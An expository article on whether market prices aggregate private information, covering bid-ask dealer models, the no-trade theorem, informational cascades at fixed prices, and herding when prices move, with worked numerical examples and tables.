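# Do market prices converge to the truth? Learning from trades under transaction costs, vanishing margins and wrong cascades

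## How a price learns from orders (to 1985)

Information aggregation is the process by which a market price comes to reflect evidence that many separate people hold. Each person's evidence is usually modest. For example, a grain trader receives a private report on the state of the crop halfway through the growing season, or a supplier notices that a company has stopped reordering parts. Neither knows what a wheat contract or a share is really worth, but each can trade on something the rest of the market does not know. Friedrich Hayek stressed in 1945 that an economy must bring such scattered knowledge together to use its resources well, and economists have long regarded prices as a main instrument for doing so.

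Suppose traders keep arriving, each with a small piece of evidence, and the price moves with their orders. Does the price settle at the true value, and if not, what stops it? By 1985 economists had a mathematical model in which one dealer trades with a stream of anonymous customers, and it gave a fairly clear first answer.

### Signals, odds and the public belief

In a simple example, an asset is worth either 1 or 0, and the two values are equally likely at the start. A private signal is evidence about the true value that only one trader sees. Here the signal is right 70% of the time, so the trader gets good news with probability 0.7 if the value is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is in one state of the world than in the other. For good news, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

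Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes a single multiplication once one works with odds, meaning the probability of the value 1 divided by the probability of the value 0:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A trader who starts at even odds and gets good news moves to odds of 7/3, a probability of 0.7. Bad news multiplies the odds by 3/7, which cancels one piece of good news. If signals are independent, meaning that one trader's news has no bearing on another's once the value is fixed, these ratios multiply. If fourteen of twenty such traders have good news and six have bad, the surplus of eight good signals gives combined odds of almost 880 to 1. That is a probability of 99.9%, although no trader alone is more than 70% sure either way.

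If everyone could see everyone else's signals, the law of large numbers would reveal the value, given enough signals. But people in a market see only orders and prices, and have to infer the signals from them. The public belief is the probability that the value is 1 rather than 0, given everything publicly observed so far. To update it after a purchase, an observer needs the purchase's likelihood ratio, which is the probability that somebody would buy if the value were 1 divided by the probability that they would buy if it were 0. When traders act on their signals, this ratio is above one. If they would all have bought whatever their signals, it is exactly one and the public belief doesn't change.

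*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of two possible outcomes. In asymptotic learning, the public belief converges with probability one to certainty in the true state. In an informational cascade, people's actions stop depending on their private signals, so observers learn nothing more. A wrong cascade is one that starts when the public belief favours the false state.

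How strong signals can get also matters. Bounded signals are limited in strength, so no single one can overturn a sufficiently extreme public belief. The 70% signal is bounded, so once the public belief has passed 0.7, a trader with bad news still thinks the high value is more likely than not. With unbounded signals, there is always some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the next person holds evidence strong enough to reverse the public belief, however extreme it is. Whether a signal is bounded depends on its likelihood ratio, not on the range of values it can take. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe two signals that both take values between 0 and 1, but the likelihood ratio stays between 1/3 and 3 for one and runs from zero to infinity for the other.

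### Why the belief settles, and where

If observers apply Bayes' rule correctly, today's public belief is the best forecast of tomorrow's, whatever the market looks like. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The property holds because anyone who expected to be more confident tomorrow would have grounds to be more confident now. Suppose the public belief stands at 0.7 and one more signal is about to become public. Good news will arrive with probability 0.58 and raise the belief to about 0.845, while bad news will arrive with probability 0.42 and lower it to 0.5. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7.

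When a belief between 0 and 1 is a martingale, its next move averages zero whatever the earlier moves were, so the expected squared moves add up to the variance of the total change. That sum cannot exceed the variance of the value itself, which is 0.25 when 0 and 1 are equally likely. A belief that kept making jumps of 0.1 would reach this bound after twenty-five jumps. The moves must therefore die out, and by the martingale convergence theorem the belief approaches a limit with probability one.

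The theorem guarantees that the public belief converges, but not that it converges to the truth. If a newspaper prints one signal about the asset that is right 70% of the time, and no further evidence ever appears, the public belief moves from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3 and stays there. In three cases out of ten, it settles on the wrong side of one half. Correct updating does make confident error rare. If the true value is 0 and the public belief starts at 0.5, the chance that it *ever* reaches 0.99 is at most one in 99. The main concern is that evidence stops arriving while the belief is still far from both 0 and 1. A market can keep producing evidence only if people keep trading on what they know, so the next section of the argument concerns the terms on which they trade.

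### The dealer who expects to break even

On many exchanges, customers trade with a market maker, or dealer, who buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a higher one, the ask. The gap between the two is the spread. Dealers need a spread to cover operating costs such as rent. In 1971 Jack Treynor, writing under the pen name Walter Bagehot, argued that they also need it because some customers know more than they do, and dealers must recover what they lose to those customers from everyone else. *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, by Copeland and Galai (1983), made this precise by treating a quote as a pair of options that the dealer gives away. Anyone with better information can exercise whichever option is profitable.

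Copeland and Galai assumed that private information becomes public right after each trade. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, dropped that assumption and let trading continue while some people still knew more than others, which allows the price to incorporate information step by step. Their dealer has no costs, faces no limit on holdings of cash or stock, and is indifferent to risk. Customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each may buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. Some are informed, and the others are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the value, such as losing a job or having savings to invest. The dealer knows how common each type is but cannot tell which type a customer is.

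Competition then determines the quotes. If one dealer's ask left an expected profit, a rival with the same information would undercut it, so each quote must yield an expected profit of zero. The ask therefore equals the expected value of the asset *given that the next customer buys*, and the bid equals its expected value given that the next customer sells. The dealer sets both prices before the customer arrives, but can allow in advance for what a purchase would reveal because the ask applies only if the customer buys. After a sale, the dealer has no reason to regret the trade, because the ask already reflected the bad news that the purchase conveyed.

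A purchase is, on average, good news about the value, so the ask lies above the current expected value, and likewise the bid lies below it. Glosten and Milgrom call the resulting spread a "purely informational phenomenon" because it comes entirely from adverse selection, the risk of dealing with someone better informed.

### The model in numbers

Suppose 40% of arrivals are informed traders with the 70% signal, and the other 60% are noise traders who buy, sell or abstain with equal probability. If the value is 1, an arrival is an informed buyer with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and a noise buyer with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20, so the probability of a purchase is 0.48. If the value is 0, the probability of an informed buyer falls to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the total to 0.32. The likelihood ratio of a purchase is therefore 0.48/0.32 = 1.5.

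A purchase thus moves the public belief from even odds to odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.60, which is the first ask. A sale divides the odds by 1.5, which gives a first bid of 0.40. An informed trader with good news values the asset at 0.70 and buys at 0.60, and one with bad news values it at 0.30 and sells at 0.40. An arrival who doesn't trade must be a noise trader, so the dealer learns nothing and leaves the quotes unchanged.

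The dealer breaks even on average. An informed buyer arrives with probability 0.2 and takes an expected 0.10 from the dealer, which costs the dealer 0.02 per arrival. A noise buyer also arrives with probability 0.2 and overpays by 0.10, which offsets this loss. The selling side works the same way, so noise traders lose 0.04 per arrival in total and informed traders gain the same amount. This equality holds well beyond this example. *The Value of Information* (2026) proposes using it to measure informed traders' profits, on the grounds that noise traders' losses are considerably easier to estimate.

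After that, each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each sale divides them by 1.5, so the whole history reduces to one number, the purchases so far minus the sales.

| Purchases minus sales | Bid | Public belief | Ask | Estimate of an informed trader with good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.840 |
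| 5 | 0.835 | 0.884 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.993 |

If the value is 1, purchases outnumber sales by 0.16 per arrival on average. The public belief passes 0.99 once purchases exceed sales by twelve, which takes about 75 arrivals. Twenty traders would be enough if they could pool their signals. Learning from orders is slower because, on average, five in every twelve purchases come from noise traders, who know nothing about the value, and the dealer has to discount every purchase equally.

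The prices at which trades happen also form a martingale, because each one equals the public belief just after the trade. A rise therefore does not tend to precede a fall, contrary to the common intuition that recorded prices bounce back and forth between bid and ask. In the table, after a purchase at 0.60 the new quotes are 0.50 and 0.692, and the next trade price is on average 0.60. Glosten and Milgrom show that prices do bounce when a dealer must also cover a cost on every trade, so the amount of bounce could help separate the part of the spread that comes from costs from the part that comes from information.

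### Why trade needs noise traders

Without noise traders, every purchase comes from an informed trader with good news, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3 and the ask rises to 0.70. That is what the trader thinks the asset is worth, so the gain from trading is zero. The gain is still zero if informed traders have signals of different quality. Suppose half are right 60% of the time and half 80%. If both groups bought, the ask would be 0.70, which the first group will not pay. The ask then has to rise to 0.80, and the second group gains nothing either.

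This is a special case of the no-trade theorem, which predates the dealer model. Milgrom and Stokey proved it in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). The theorem concerns people who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret signals, and have already made every exchange worth making for insurance or consumption. If private news then gives them different opinions, they still do not trade, because the only remaining motive is to win a bet, and each side's willingness to bet is evidence against the other's opinion.

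Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the logic with a bet between two people on whether A or B is true. Of five possible reports, 1 and 4 favour A, 2 and 5 favour B, and 3 is neutral. The first person recognises report 5 but cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second recognises report 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. When report 3 arrives, the first person knows only that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of A at two thirds, while the second knows only that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of B at two thirds. If both act on these estimates alone, they agree to the bet.

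But the second person would never bet on B after seeing report 1. So the first person would refuse to back A when holding "1 or 2", because an accepted bet would mean the report was 2, which favours B. Likewise, the second person would refuse to bet when holding "4 or 5", because the first never backs A after seeing report 5. So when the first person holds "3 or 4", she can expect the second to accept only if the report is 3, where the odds are exactly even. She no longer has a two-to-one edge, so even the slightest dislike of risk makes her decline.

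The argument requires it to be common knowledge that the trade suits both sides, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If the chain stops after a step or two, the two people bet. Real markets are busy, so some condition of the theorem must fail in them. The natural candidates are that people may reason less deeply than this, or may have other reasons to trade. Glosten and Milgrom chose the second explanation. They gave their customers differing personal needs for the asset, and noted that without such differences the dealer's spread would widen until all trade stopped.

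Noise traders therefore help bring information into prices. They lose money on average, and those losses pay informed traders to reveal what they know. If nobody could profit from a signal, it would also be hard to explain why anyone would pay for one, a puzzle associated with Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz.

### When the market shuts down

The noise traders in the worked example accept any price. Real ones might not, which makes the model fragile. Glosten and Milgrom consider a stock worth either 11 or 1, insiders who know which, and ordinary customers whose personal valuations are spread evenly between zero and twice the expected value. They report that with 30% insiders, the dealer may find no ask price at which it breaks even.

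For example, a stock with a 10% chance of being worth 11 and a 90% chance of being worth 1 has an expected value of 2. Assume that 30% of arriving customers are insiders who know the stock's value, and that no ordinary customer pays 4 or more. At any ask between 2 and 4, the dealer loses an average of at least 0.21 per arrival to insiders and earns at most 0.175 from ordinary buyers. At higher asks only insiders buy, so no ask works. The dealer can still buy at about 1.49, because some ordinary owners will sell at almost any price. If the two values were equally likely, an ask near 7.94 would work with the same share of insiders, so the failure depends on the starting belief as well as on that share. When ordinary customers' valuations span a narrower range, there may be no workable bid or ask.

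The same thing happens in the running example if the noise traders refuse to trade at a price more than 0.08 away from the expected value. At a belief of 0.50 the break-even ask is 0.60, so they stay away. With only informed traders left to buy, the ask rises to 0.70, and nobody has a reason to trade. The public belief then stays at 0.50 permanently, even though informed traders keep arriving with useful signals. At a belief of 0.90 the break-even quotes are 0.857 and 0.931, both within the limit, so trading continues. This kind of shutdown therefore happens where uncertainty is greatest, which is also where more information would be worth most.

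A closed market cannot reopen on its own. Without trade, orders don't reveal the insiders' information, and the spread stays too wide for trade. In Glosten and Milgrom's account, the market stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way, such as a public announcement. They also saw that the zero-profit rule is partly responsible. A customer's order informs later customers, but a dealer who must break even on every trade cannot pay the customer for that benefit. Everyone could gain if the dealer lost money on some early trades and made it back once the spread had narrowed.

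This kind of shutdown cannot happen when noise traders' demand is inelastic, meaning they trade whatever the price. As the ask rises, the dealer's losses to informed traders shrink towards zero while the gains from noise traders grow, so the dealer must break even at some ask.

### What the spread does to learning

While trade continues, the spread is a side effect of learning and shrinks as learning proceeds. More informed traders widen it at first, because each order is riskier for the dealer, but for the same reason each order moves the price further. Raising the informed share in the running example from 40% to 60% raises the first ask from 0.60 to about 0.64 and cuts the average number of arrivals needed to reach a belief of 0.99 from 75 to about 38. Glosten and Milgrom found that when insiders are few and know the value, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread at any given belief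 and cuts the time to near-certainty to about a quarter.

The spread vanishes only if the value stays fixed. In *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, Roşu (2022) lets the value drift at random between trades, with informed traders who see its current level. The dealer then never finishes learning, and the spread settles at a positive level. Surprisingly, that level does not depend on how many traders are informed. This is because the information in an order sets the spread, and in the long run orders must remove as much uncertainty per period as the drift adds, which is the same whoever is trading. Roşu gets this result in closed form by having the dealer approximate beliefs with a normal distribution, and numerical checks put the exact solution fairly close to it. The price still follows the value, but with larger errors when few traders are informed.

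Glosten and Milgrom proved that, for a fixed value, the dealer's estimate and the arriving traders' estimates converge to each other as trades accumulate, provided that neither purchases nor sales become vanishingly rare. In the running example, the estimates must also converge to the truth. An informed trader's good news always multiplies the public odds by 7/3, so the two estimates can come together only if both approach 0 or 1, and a public belief that follows Bayes' rule does not approach the wrong one. The general proof of convergence to the truth came in the 1990s.

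The spread does not stop this process, because it is never wide enough to deter informed traders. The ask is an average over everyone who might be buying, including noise traders who know nothing, so it is always below what a trader with good news thinks the asset is worth. However extreme the public belief, the dealer sets the ask by multiplying the public odds by 1.5, while a trader with good news multiplies them by 7/3. Informed traders therefore keep buying after good news and selling after bad, and every order remains as informative as the first. But their profit per trade shrinks from 0.10 at the start to about 0.004 once there have been ten more purchases than sales. By then, even a small fixed fee per trade would wipe it out.

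## Wrong cascades at a fixed price (1992 to 2000)

In the dealer model, the price moves with every order, but many of the things people learn about from one another have prices that don't. A restaurant charges the same for dinner whether it is full or empty, and a farmer pays about the same for a new kind of seed whether or not the neighbours have planted it. In 1992, two papers independently showed that people who choose in turn at a fixed price can stop learning from each other almost at once, even if they all reason perfectly.

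*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrated the idea with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. A hundred people arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal of the same quality and can see where earlier arrivals went. Suppose 99 of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A comes first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first one's signal must have been. It cancels her own signal for B, so the starting odds tip her towards A. She would have gone to A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled signals make it practically certain that B is better.

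The second person did the best she could for herself, but if she had followed her own signal, the third person would have known two signals instead of one, gone to B, and led everyone else there. Banerjee called this harm to the people behind her the "herd externality". One remedy he proposed was to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. In a large enough population, people would agree to this rule before they knew their own place in the queue.

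### Four people and a lead of two

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a model that is easier to compare with the dealer's market. The value is again 1 or 0 with equal probability, but there are no noise traders, and everyone has a 70% signal, like the informed traders in that market. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Adopting costs everyone 0.5. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

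The first person adopts after good news and rejects after bad news, so the choice reveals the signal.

Suppose the first person adopted, so the public belief is 0.70. If the second person also has good news, her estimate rises to 0.845 and she adopts. If she has bad news, the two signals cancel, her estimate is 0.50, and she is indifferent. If we assume for now that indifferent people follow their own signal, she then rejects, so her choice also reveals her signal.

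If the first two adopted, the third person starts from a public belief of 0.845. A bad signal would lower his estimate only to 0.70, still well above the cost, so he adopts whatever his signal is. If the first two made opposite choices, their signals cancel and he is in the first person's position.

The fourth person learns nothing from a third adoption in a row, because the third person would have adopted whatever his own signal was. She faces the same decision as he did and also adopts, as does everyone after her. If the first two people made opposite choices and the third adopted, the fourth is in the second person's position.

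Only the lead matters, meaning adoptions minus rejections before a cascade starts.

| Lead | Public belief | Estimate after good news | Estimate after bad news | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.300 | Follows the signal |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.500 | Follows the signal |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.700 | Adopts either way |

Similarly, once rejections lead by two, everyone after that rejects too. The order in which signals arrive can therefore determine whether people adopt or reject. If two people with good news come first and two with bad news follow, everyone adopts, but if the same four arrive in the reverse order, everyone rejects.

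Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that, under mild conditions, a cascade eventually starts with probability one whenever signals take a finite number of values. In this example, only 3.4 people on average use their own signals before the cascade starts. Everyone in this queue is informed, yet the belief never exceeds 0.845. In the dealer's market, where 60% of arrivals know nothing, the belief passes 0.99 after about 75 arrivals.

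### How often the crowd is wrong

Let *p* be the probability that a signal is right, and take people in pairs, starting from a lead of zero. Both members of a pair have the right signal with probability *p*², which starts a correct cascade. Both have the wrong signal with probability (1−*p*)², which starts a wrong one. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore the probability that both are wrong, given that they agree:

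(1−*p*)² / (*p*² + (1−*p*)²)

With *p* = 0.7, the probability of a wrong cascade is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. The public belief, updated by Bayes' rule, is 0.845 when an adoption cascade starts, which also implies that such cascades are right 84.5% of the time. A person who chose alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching others helps. But if 21 people published their signals, the majority would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

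The formula depends on the rule that indifferent people follow their own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had them toss a coin instead. A second person whose signal contradicts the first person's choice then copies that choice half the time, so two adoptions in a row are weaker evidence. The public belief after them is only 0.753, which still makes the third person ignore a bad signal. The probability of a wrong cascade becomes (1−*p*)(2−*p*) / (2(1−*p*+*p*²)), or 24.7% in this example.

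| Signal is right | Error when choosing alone | Wrong cascade if ties go to own signal | Wrong cascade if a coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Watching others helps least when people's own signals are weak and they most need help. The gap between the last two columns also has the odd implication that overconfidence can help others, as the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues points out. Someone who slightly overrates her own signal follows it at a tie instead of tossing a coin, so everyone behind her learns more. If everyone facing a tie followed their own signals, wrong cascades would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%.

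### Why cascades break easily

Once a cascade begins, further adoptions don't change the public belief, so two million adoptions are no better evidence than the first two. A little new public information can therefore undo the cascade, even though everyone is doing the same thing.

Suppose an independent laboratory whose tests are right 70% of the time tests the product during an adoption cascade and gets a bad result. The public belief falls from 0.845 to 0.70. The next person with bad news is then indifferent and rejects, so choices carry information again. The probability that the crowd ends up in a rejection cascade is about 59% if the value really is 0, but only about 5% if the value is 1 and the test was wrong. If people break ties by tossing a coin, a test that is right just 57% of the time is enough to make the next person use her own signal again.

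Bikhchandani and colleagues offered cases from farming. Iowa farmers in the 1930s waited nine years on average between hearing of hybrid corn and planting it, and they suggest that new evidence eventually broke a cascade of rejection. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using a hybrid seed went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 and back to 3% by 1949. The seed yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. These cases show how suddenly a crowd can change its mind, but they are weak evidence for cascades, since a farmer who has grown and eaten a crop no longer relies on the neighbours' choices.

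Public information can make the crowd less accurate if it arrives too early. If the laboratory publishes a test that is right 71% of the time before anyone chooses, the test outweighs every private signal. Everyone follows it from the start, and the crowd is right 71% of the time instead of 84.5%. Once a cascade has begun, people's choices no longer convey any information, so a public report can only add some. Repeated reports eventually correct the crowd. In the 1992 paper, with signals that are right 75% of the time and coin tosses at ties, the share of correct cascades after 1,000 people is 81%. An average of one public report per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

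### When learning succeeds anyway

In the adoption model, no signal is stronger than 7 to 3, and this limit stops the crowd from learning. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, allowed almost any kind of signal, as long as none proves the state. They showed that if people face the same fixed cost and have the same preferences, and signals can be arbitrarily strong, the public belief converges to the truth with probability one, and from some point on everybody makes the right choice. If signal strength is bounded, the belief stops short of certainty. Unless everyone was going to make the right choice from the outset, the crowd then settles on the wrong one with positive probability.

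To see why learning fails when signals are bounded, suppose that no signal has a likelihood ratio above *M* or below 1/*M*. Once the public odds exceed *M*, even the worst signal leaves the expected value above the cost, so everyone adopts and the odds stop moving. The adoption that takes the odds past *M* multiplies them by at most *M*, because an adoption is never stronger evidence than the best signal that could have led to it. Starting from even odds, the public odds can therefore never exceed *M*², and the crowd is wrong with probability at least 1/(1+*M*²). For *M* = 7/3 this minimum is 15.5%, the figure derived above. If signals can be as strong as 99 to 1, the minimum is about one in 10,000. In either case, the actual error probability may be larger than the minimum.

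The argument for unbounded signals works by contradiction. Suppose the public belief settled at 0.95. The next person would always have some chance of holding bad news strong enough to overturn odds of 19 to 1, and that chance would be higher if the value were 0 than if it were 1. Each choice would therefore carry a roughly constant amount of information, and the accumulating evidence would push the belief away from 0.95, so it could not have settled there. The same holds for any other belief strictly between 0 and 1. The belief can therefore settle only at 0 or 1, and correct updating does not lead to certainty in the wrong value.

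*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on the article, works through an example. The signal is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and with even starting odds, someone who sees *s* puts the probability of the high value at exactly *s*. If the cost is 0.5, each adoption adds 2 to the public odds in favour, and each rejection adds 2 to the odds against. After ten adoptions in a row, the odds are 21 to 1, a belief of about 0.95. Because those ten people mostly followed each other, one rejection can outweigh all their adoptions. If the eleventh person rejects, everyone infers that she has seen a very low signal, and the belief drops to 0.33.

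This kind of learning can be very slow. If the first ten people had published their signals, the odds would typically have reached about 22,000 to 1 instead of 21 to 1.

### Herds without cascades

The example also separates two ideas that coincide in the 1992 model. In Smith and Sørensen's terms, a herd begins when everyone from some point on makes the same choice. A cascade requires more: the belief must be so extreme that no signal could change anyone's choice. With unbounded signals, a herd forms with probability one but a cascade never does. Everyone in the herd could have dissented, and it just happens that nobody does. (Finance researchers later gave the word "herding" a different meaning, which concerns trading with the past trend.)

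Herds can also be wrong without a cascade. The lecture notes describe a bounded signal that takes a continuous range of values, for which the public belief approaches either 0.6 or 1/3. A cascade would begin at either point, but the belief moves closer with every conforming choice without ever reaching it. Researchers call this a limit cascade. Dissent remains possible but becomes rare so quickly that the crowd may stay wrong forever, which happens half the time if the value is 0.

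Even with unbounded signals, people may not learn the truth if they want different things. Suppose 70% of drivers on a road are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas, and nobody is sure which of two branches leads where. If everyone knew, the busier branch would be the one to Houston. But at some intermediate belief, the share of drivers on each branch is the same whichever way the roads run. Drivers then learn nothing from the traffic, although every driver is using private information. Smith and Sørensen called this confounded learning and showed that it does not depend on a coincidence in the numbers.

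It is less clear how much the distinction between bounded and unbounded signals matters in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that no data could distinguish extremely rare, extremely strong signals from signals that do not exist. The first thousand people would also see little difference between learning that takes a million people and learning that never happens.

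### The missing price

Banerjee (1992) called the options in his model "assets" and thought herding might help explain why asset prices fluctuate as much as they do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) listed booms and crashes among the things cascades could account for. But neither model contains a price that responds to demand. A person with bad news joins an adoption cascade because she can pay 0.50 for something she thinks is worth 0.70. If the cost had risen with the public belief to 0.845, she would have refused, and the next person would have learned something from her refusal.

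The fixed price is not the only possible cause of wrong cascades. People in the adoption model can only say yes or no, and Banerjee conjectured that choices would reveal much more if people could vary the size of their investment with the strength of their evidence. Investors usually can vary the size of their trades, and share prices move, so it was unclear whether these results applied to financial markets. It was also unclear whether a price that moved with each trade would prevent wrong cascades.

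## Moving prices prevent cascades but not herding (from 1998)

A price that moves with every trade prevents wrong cascades. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, proved this by placing the people from the adoption queue in Glosten and Milgrom's market, where a dealer resets the price after each order. They also found that traders may still follow the crowd against their own first assessment, and that the crowd may be wrong for a while.

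Their simplest example leaves out the spread, so the dealer buys and sells at the public belief itself. The value is 1 or 0, and each trader's signal is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half. If the public belief is *π*, a trader with good news puts the probability of the high value at

*πp* / (*πp* + (1−*π*)(1−*p*))

This is above *π* unless *π* is already 0 or 1. For bad news, swapping *p* and 1−*p* gives a value below *π*. Traders with good news therefore want to buy and those with bad news want to sell, however many people have bought before them.

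When the price is fixed at 0.50, a person needs to know only whether the asset is worth more than 0.50, and she can infer that from a long run of earlier choices without using her own signal. When the price moves, she needs to know whether the asset is worth more than everyone else thinks, and earlier choices cannot help her because the price already reflects them.

### Why a cascade cannot start

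Real dealers charge a spread, so a proof has to show that the spread never shuts out every informed trader. Suppose, for contradiction, that a cascade has begun. The probability of each order then doesn't depend on the asset's value, so the dealer learns nothing from an order. Competition sets the ask at the expected value given a purchase and the bid at the expected value given a sale. Both now equal the public estimate, so the spread is zero.

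Some informed trader, however, has a signal that moves her estimate away from the public one. Her estimate, averaged over all the signals she might have received, must equal the public estimate, so if some signals lower it, others raise it. With no spread, she buys after the favourable signals and sells after the unfavourable ones. A purchase is then evidence of a higher value, which contradicts the assumption that a cascade had begun.

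Avery and Zemsky's result depends heavily on their assumption that useful private information is always present. At a fixed price, this assumption would not prevent a cascade, since one starts in the adoption queue even though everyone there has useful information. In the dealer's market, however, the spread closes once orders stop being informative, so any difference of opinion leads to trade.

The proof also requires a market without frictions and noise traders who never leave. If the noise traders left, the no-trade theorem would apply and the market would close. If each trade carried a fixed fee, a gap would remain between what buyers pay and what sellers receive even when orders carried no information, and the contradiction would no longer follow.

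### Weak signals are enough

Glosten and Milgrom had shown that the dealer's estimate and the traders' estimates approach each other. Avery and Zemsky proved that the bid and the ask converge to the true value with probability one. The public belief is a martingale, so it must converge. Their condition on private information requires that, as long as the price is some distance from the true value, some trader's estimate differs from the price by at least a certain amount. Orders then stay informative, so the belief cannot settle at a wrong price. Since correct updating does not lead to certainty in a wrong value either, the belief must converge to the true one.

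Learning succeeds in the dealer's market even if signals are bounded, because no trader has to overturn the public belief. This is the main contrast with Smith and Sørensen's result for a fixed cost, where learning is certain to succeed only if some signals are strong enough to overturn any public belief. The dealer's spread never keeps out a trader with the 70% signal, so each purchase is as informative as the last, however extreme the belief has become.

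In the running example, a purchase adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the logarithm of the public odds, and a sale subtracts the same amount. When the value is 1, purchases outnumber sales by 0.16 per arrival on average, so the logarithm rises by about 0.16 × 0.405, or 0.065, per arrival. A belief of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is about 4.6, so reaching it takes roughly 70 arrivals on average. The figure of 75 given earlier is a little higher because the price moves in whole steps and overshoots 99%. Each further tenfold increase in the odds takes about 35 more arrivals. In Smith and Sørensen's example with unbounded signals, each further adoption adds only 2 to the odds.

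The average is 75 arrivals, but the standard deviation is about 48, so some markets reach 99% in 30 arrivals and others need well over 100. Weaker information slows learning, sometimes by a great deal, but does not stop it. With 10% informed arrivals instead of 40%, the market needs about 1,000 arrivals on average to reach 99%, and with 5% it needs about 3,900. If the informed share stays at 40% but signals are right only 55% of the time, it needs about 1,150.

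### How wrong the price can be

Prices that converge in the long run could still spend years far from the truth, so Avery and Zemsky also asked how large the errors can be on the way. They proved that the variance of the value limits the total movement of prices, just as it limits that of a public belief, whatever strategies the traders use. Even widespread herding therefore cannot make prices more volatile in total than the uncertainty about the value justifies.

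Large bubbles must also be rare. If the value is 0 and the price starts at 0.5, the chance that the price ever reaches *x* is at most (1−*x*)/*x*, which is one in three for a price of 0.75 and one in nine for 0.9. In the running example, the price of a worthless asset passes 0.77 at some point in 30% of cases and 0.9 in 9%.

These limits apply to averages and assume a dealer who knows how the market works and updates correctly. A price can still be badly wrong on a particular day. The limits also don't determine whether traders follow their own information or the crowd, which is separate from volatility.

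### What herding means when prices move

In a financial market, herding means trading with the past trend against one's own initial assessment. In Avery and Zemsky's precise definition, a trader herds by buying if she would have sold at the opening bid, the price has risen since then, and she now values the asset above the current ask. Herding by selling is the mirror image. A contrarian also reverses her initial assessment but trades against the trend, for example by buying after a fall.

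Neither can happen when the value is 1 or 0, because a trader with bad news always has an estimate below the price. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) cites two laboratory studies that support this prediction. Avery and Zemsky extended the result to all signals they called monotonic. A signal is monotonic if the trader's estimate always lies between the public estimate and one fixed number, whatever trades have occurred.

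Suppose a trader with a monotonic signal buys after the price has risen. Her estimate is above the public one, so her fixed number must be too. The public estimate has risen since the opening, so her fixed number is also above the opening price. Her opening estimate was therefore not below the opening price, so she would not have sold at the start and is not herding now.

### When traders know whether there is any news

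Herding becomes possible when traders know something that a single price cannot reflect. In Avery and Zemsky's example, the value is 1/2 unless an event has affected the company, in which case it is 0 or 1. Informed traders know whether an event has occurred, and if it has, each gets an imperfect signal about whether it was good or bad. The dealer has neither piece of information. Avery and Zemsky call this event uncertainty, an idea that Easley and O'Hara introduced in 1992.

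In this example, 40% of arriving traders are informed and their signals are 70% accurate, as usual. The chance of an event is one in a thousand, with good and bad events equally likely. An event has occurred, and the market opens with a run of purchases.

| Purchases in a row | Chance of an event, for the dealer | Dealer's estimate of the value | Estimate of an informed trader with bad news | That trader's choice |
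|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.300 | Sells |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.500 | 0.391 | Sells |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.501 | 0.491 | Sells |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.502 | 0.591 | Buys |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.507 | 0.591 | Buys |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.520 | 0.591 | Buys |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.553 | 0.591 | Abstains |

After the three purchases, the dealer thinks it very likely that nothing has happened and that the buyers were noise traders, so the price hardly moves. The informed trader knows that something has happened, and she takes the purchases as strong enough evidence of a good event to outweigh her own bad news. The asset looks underpriced to her, so she buys.

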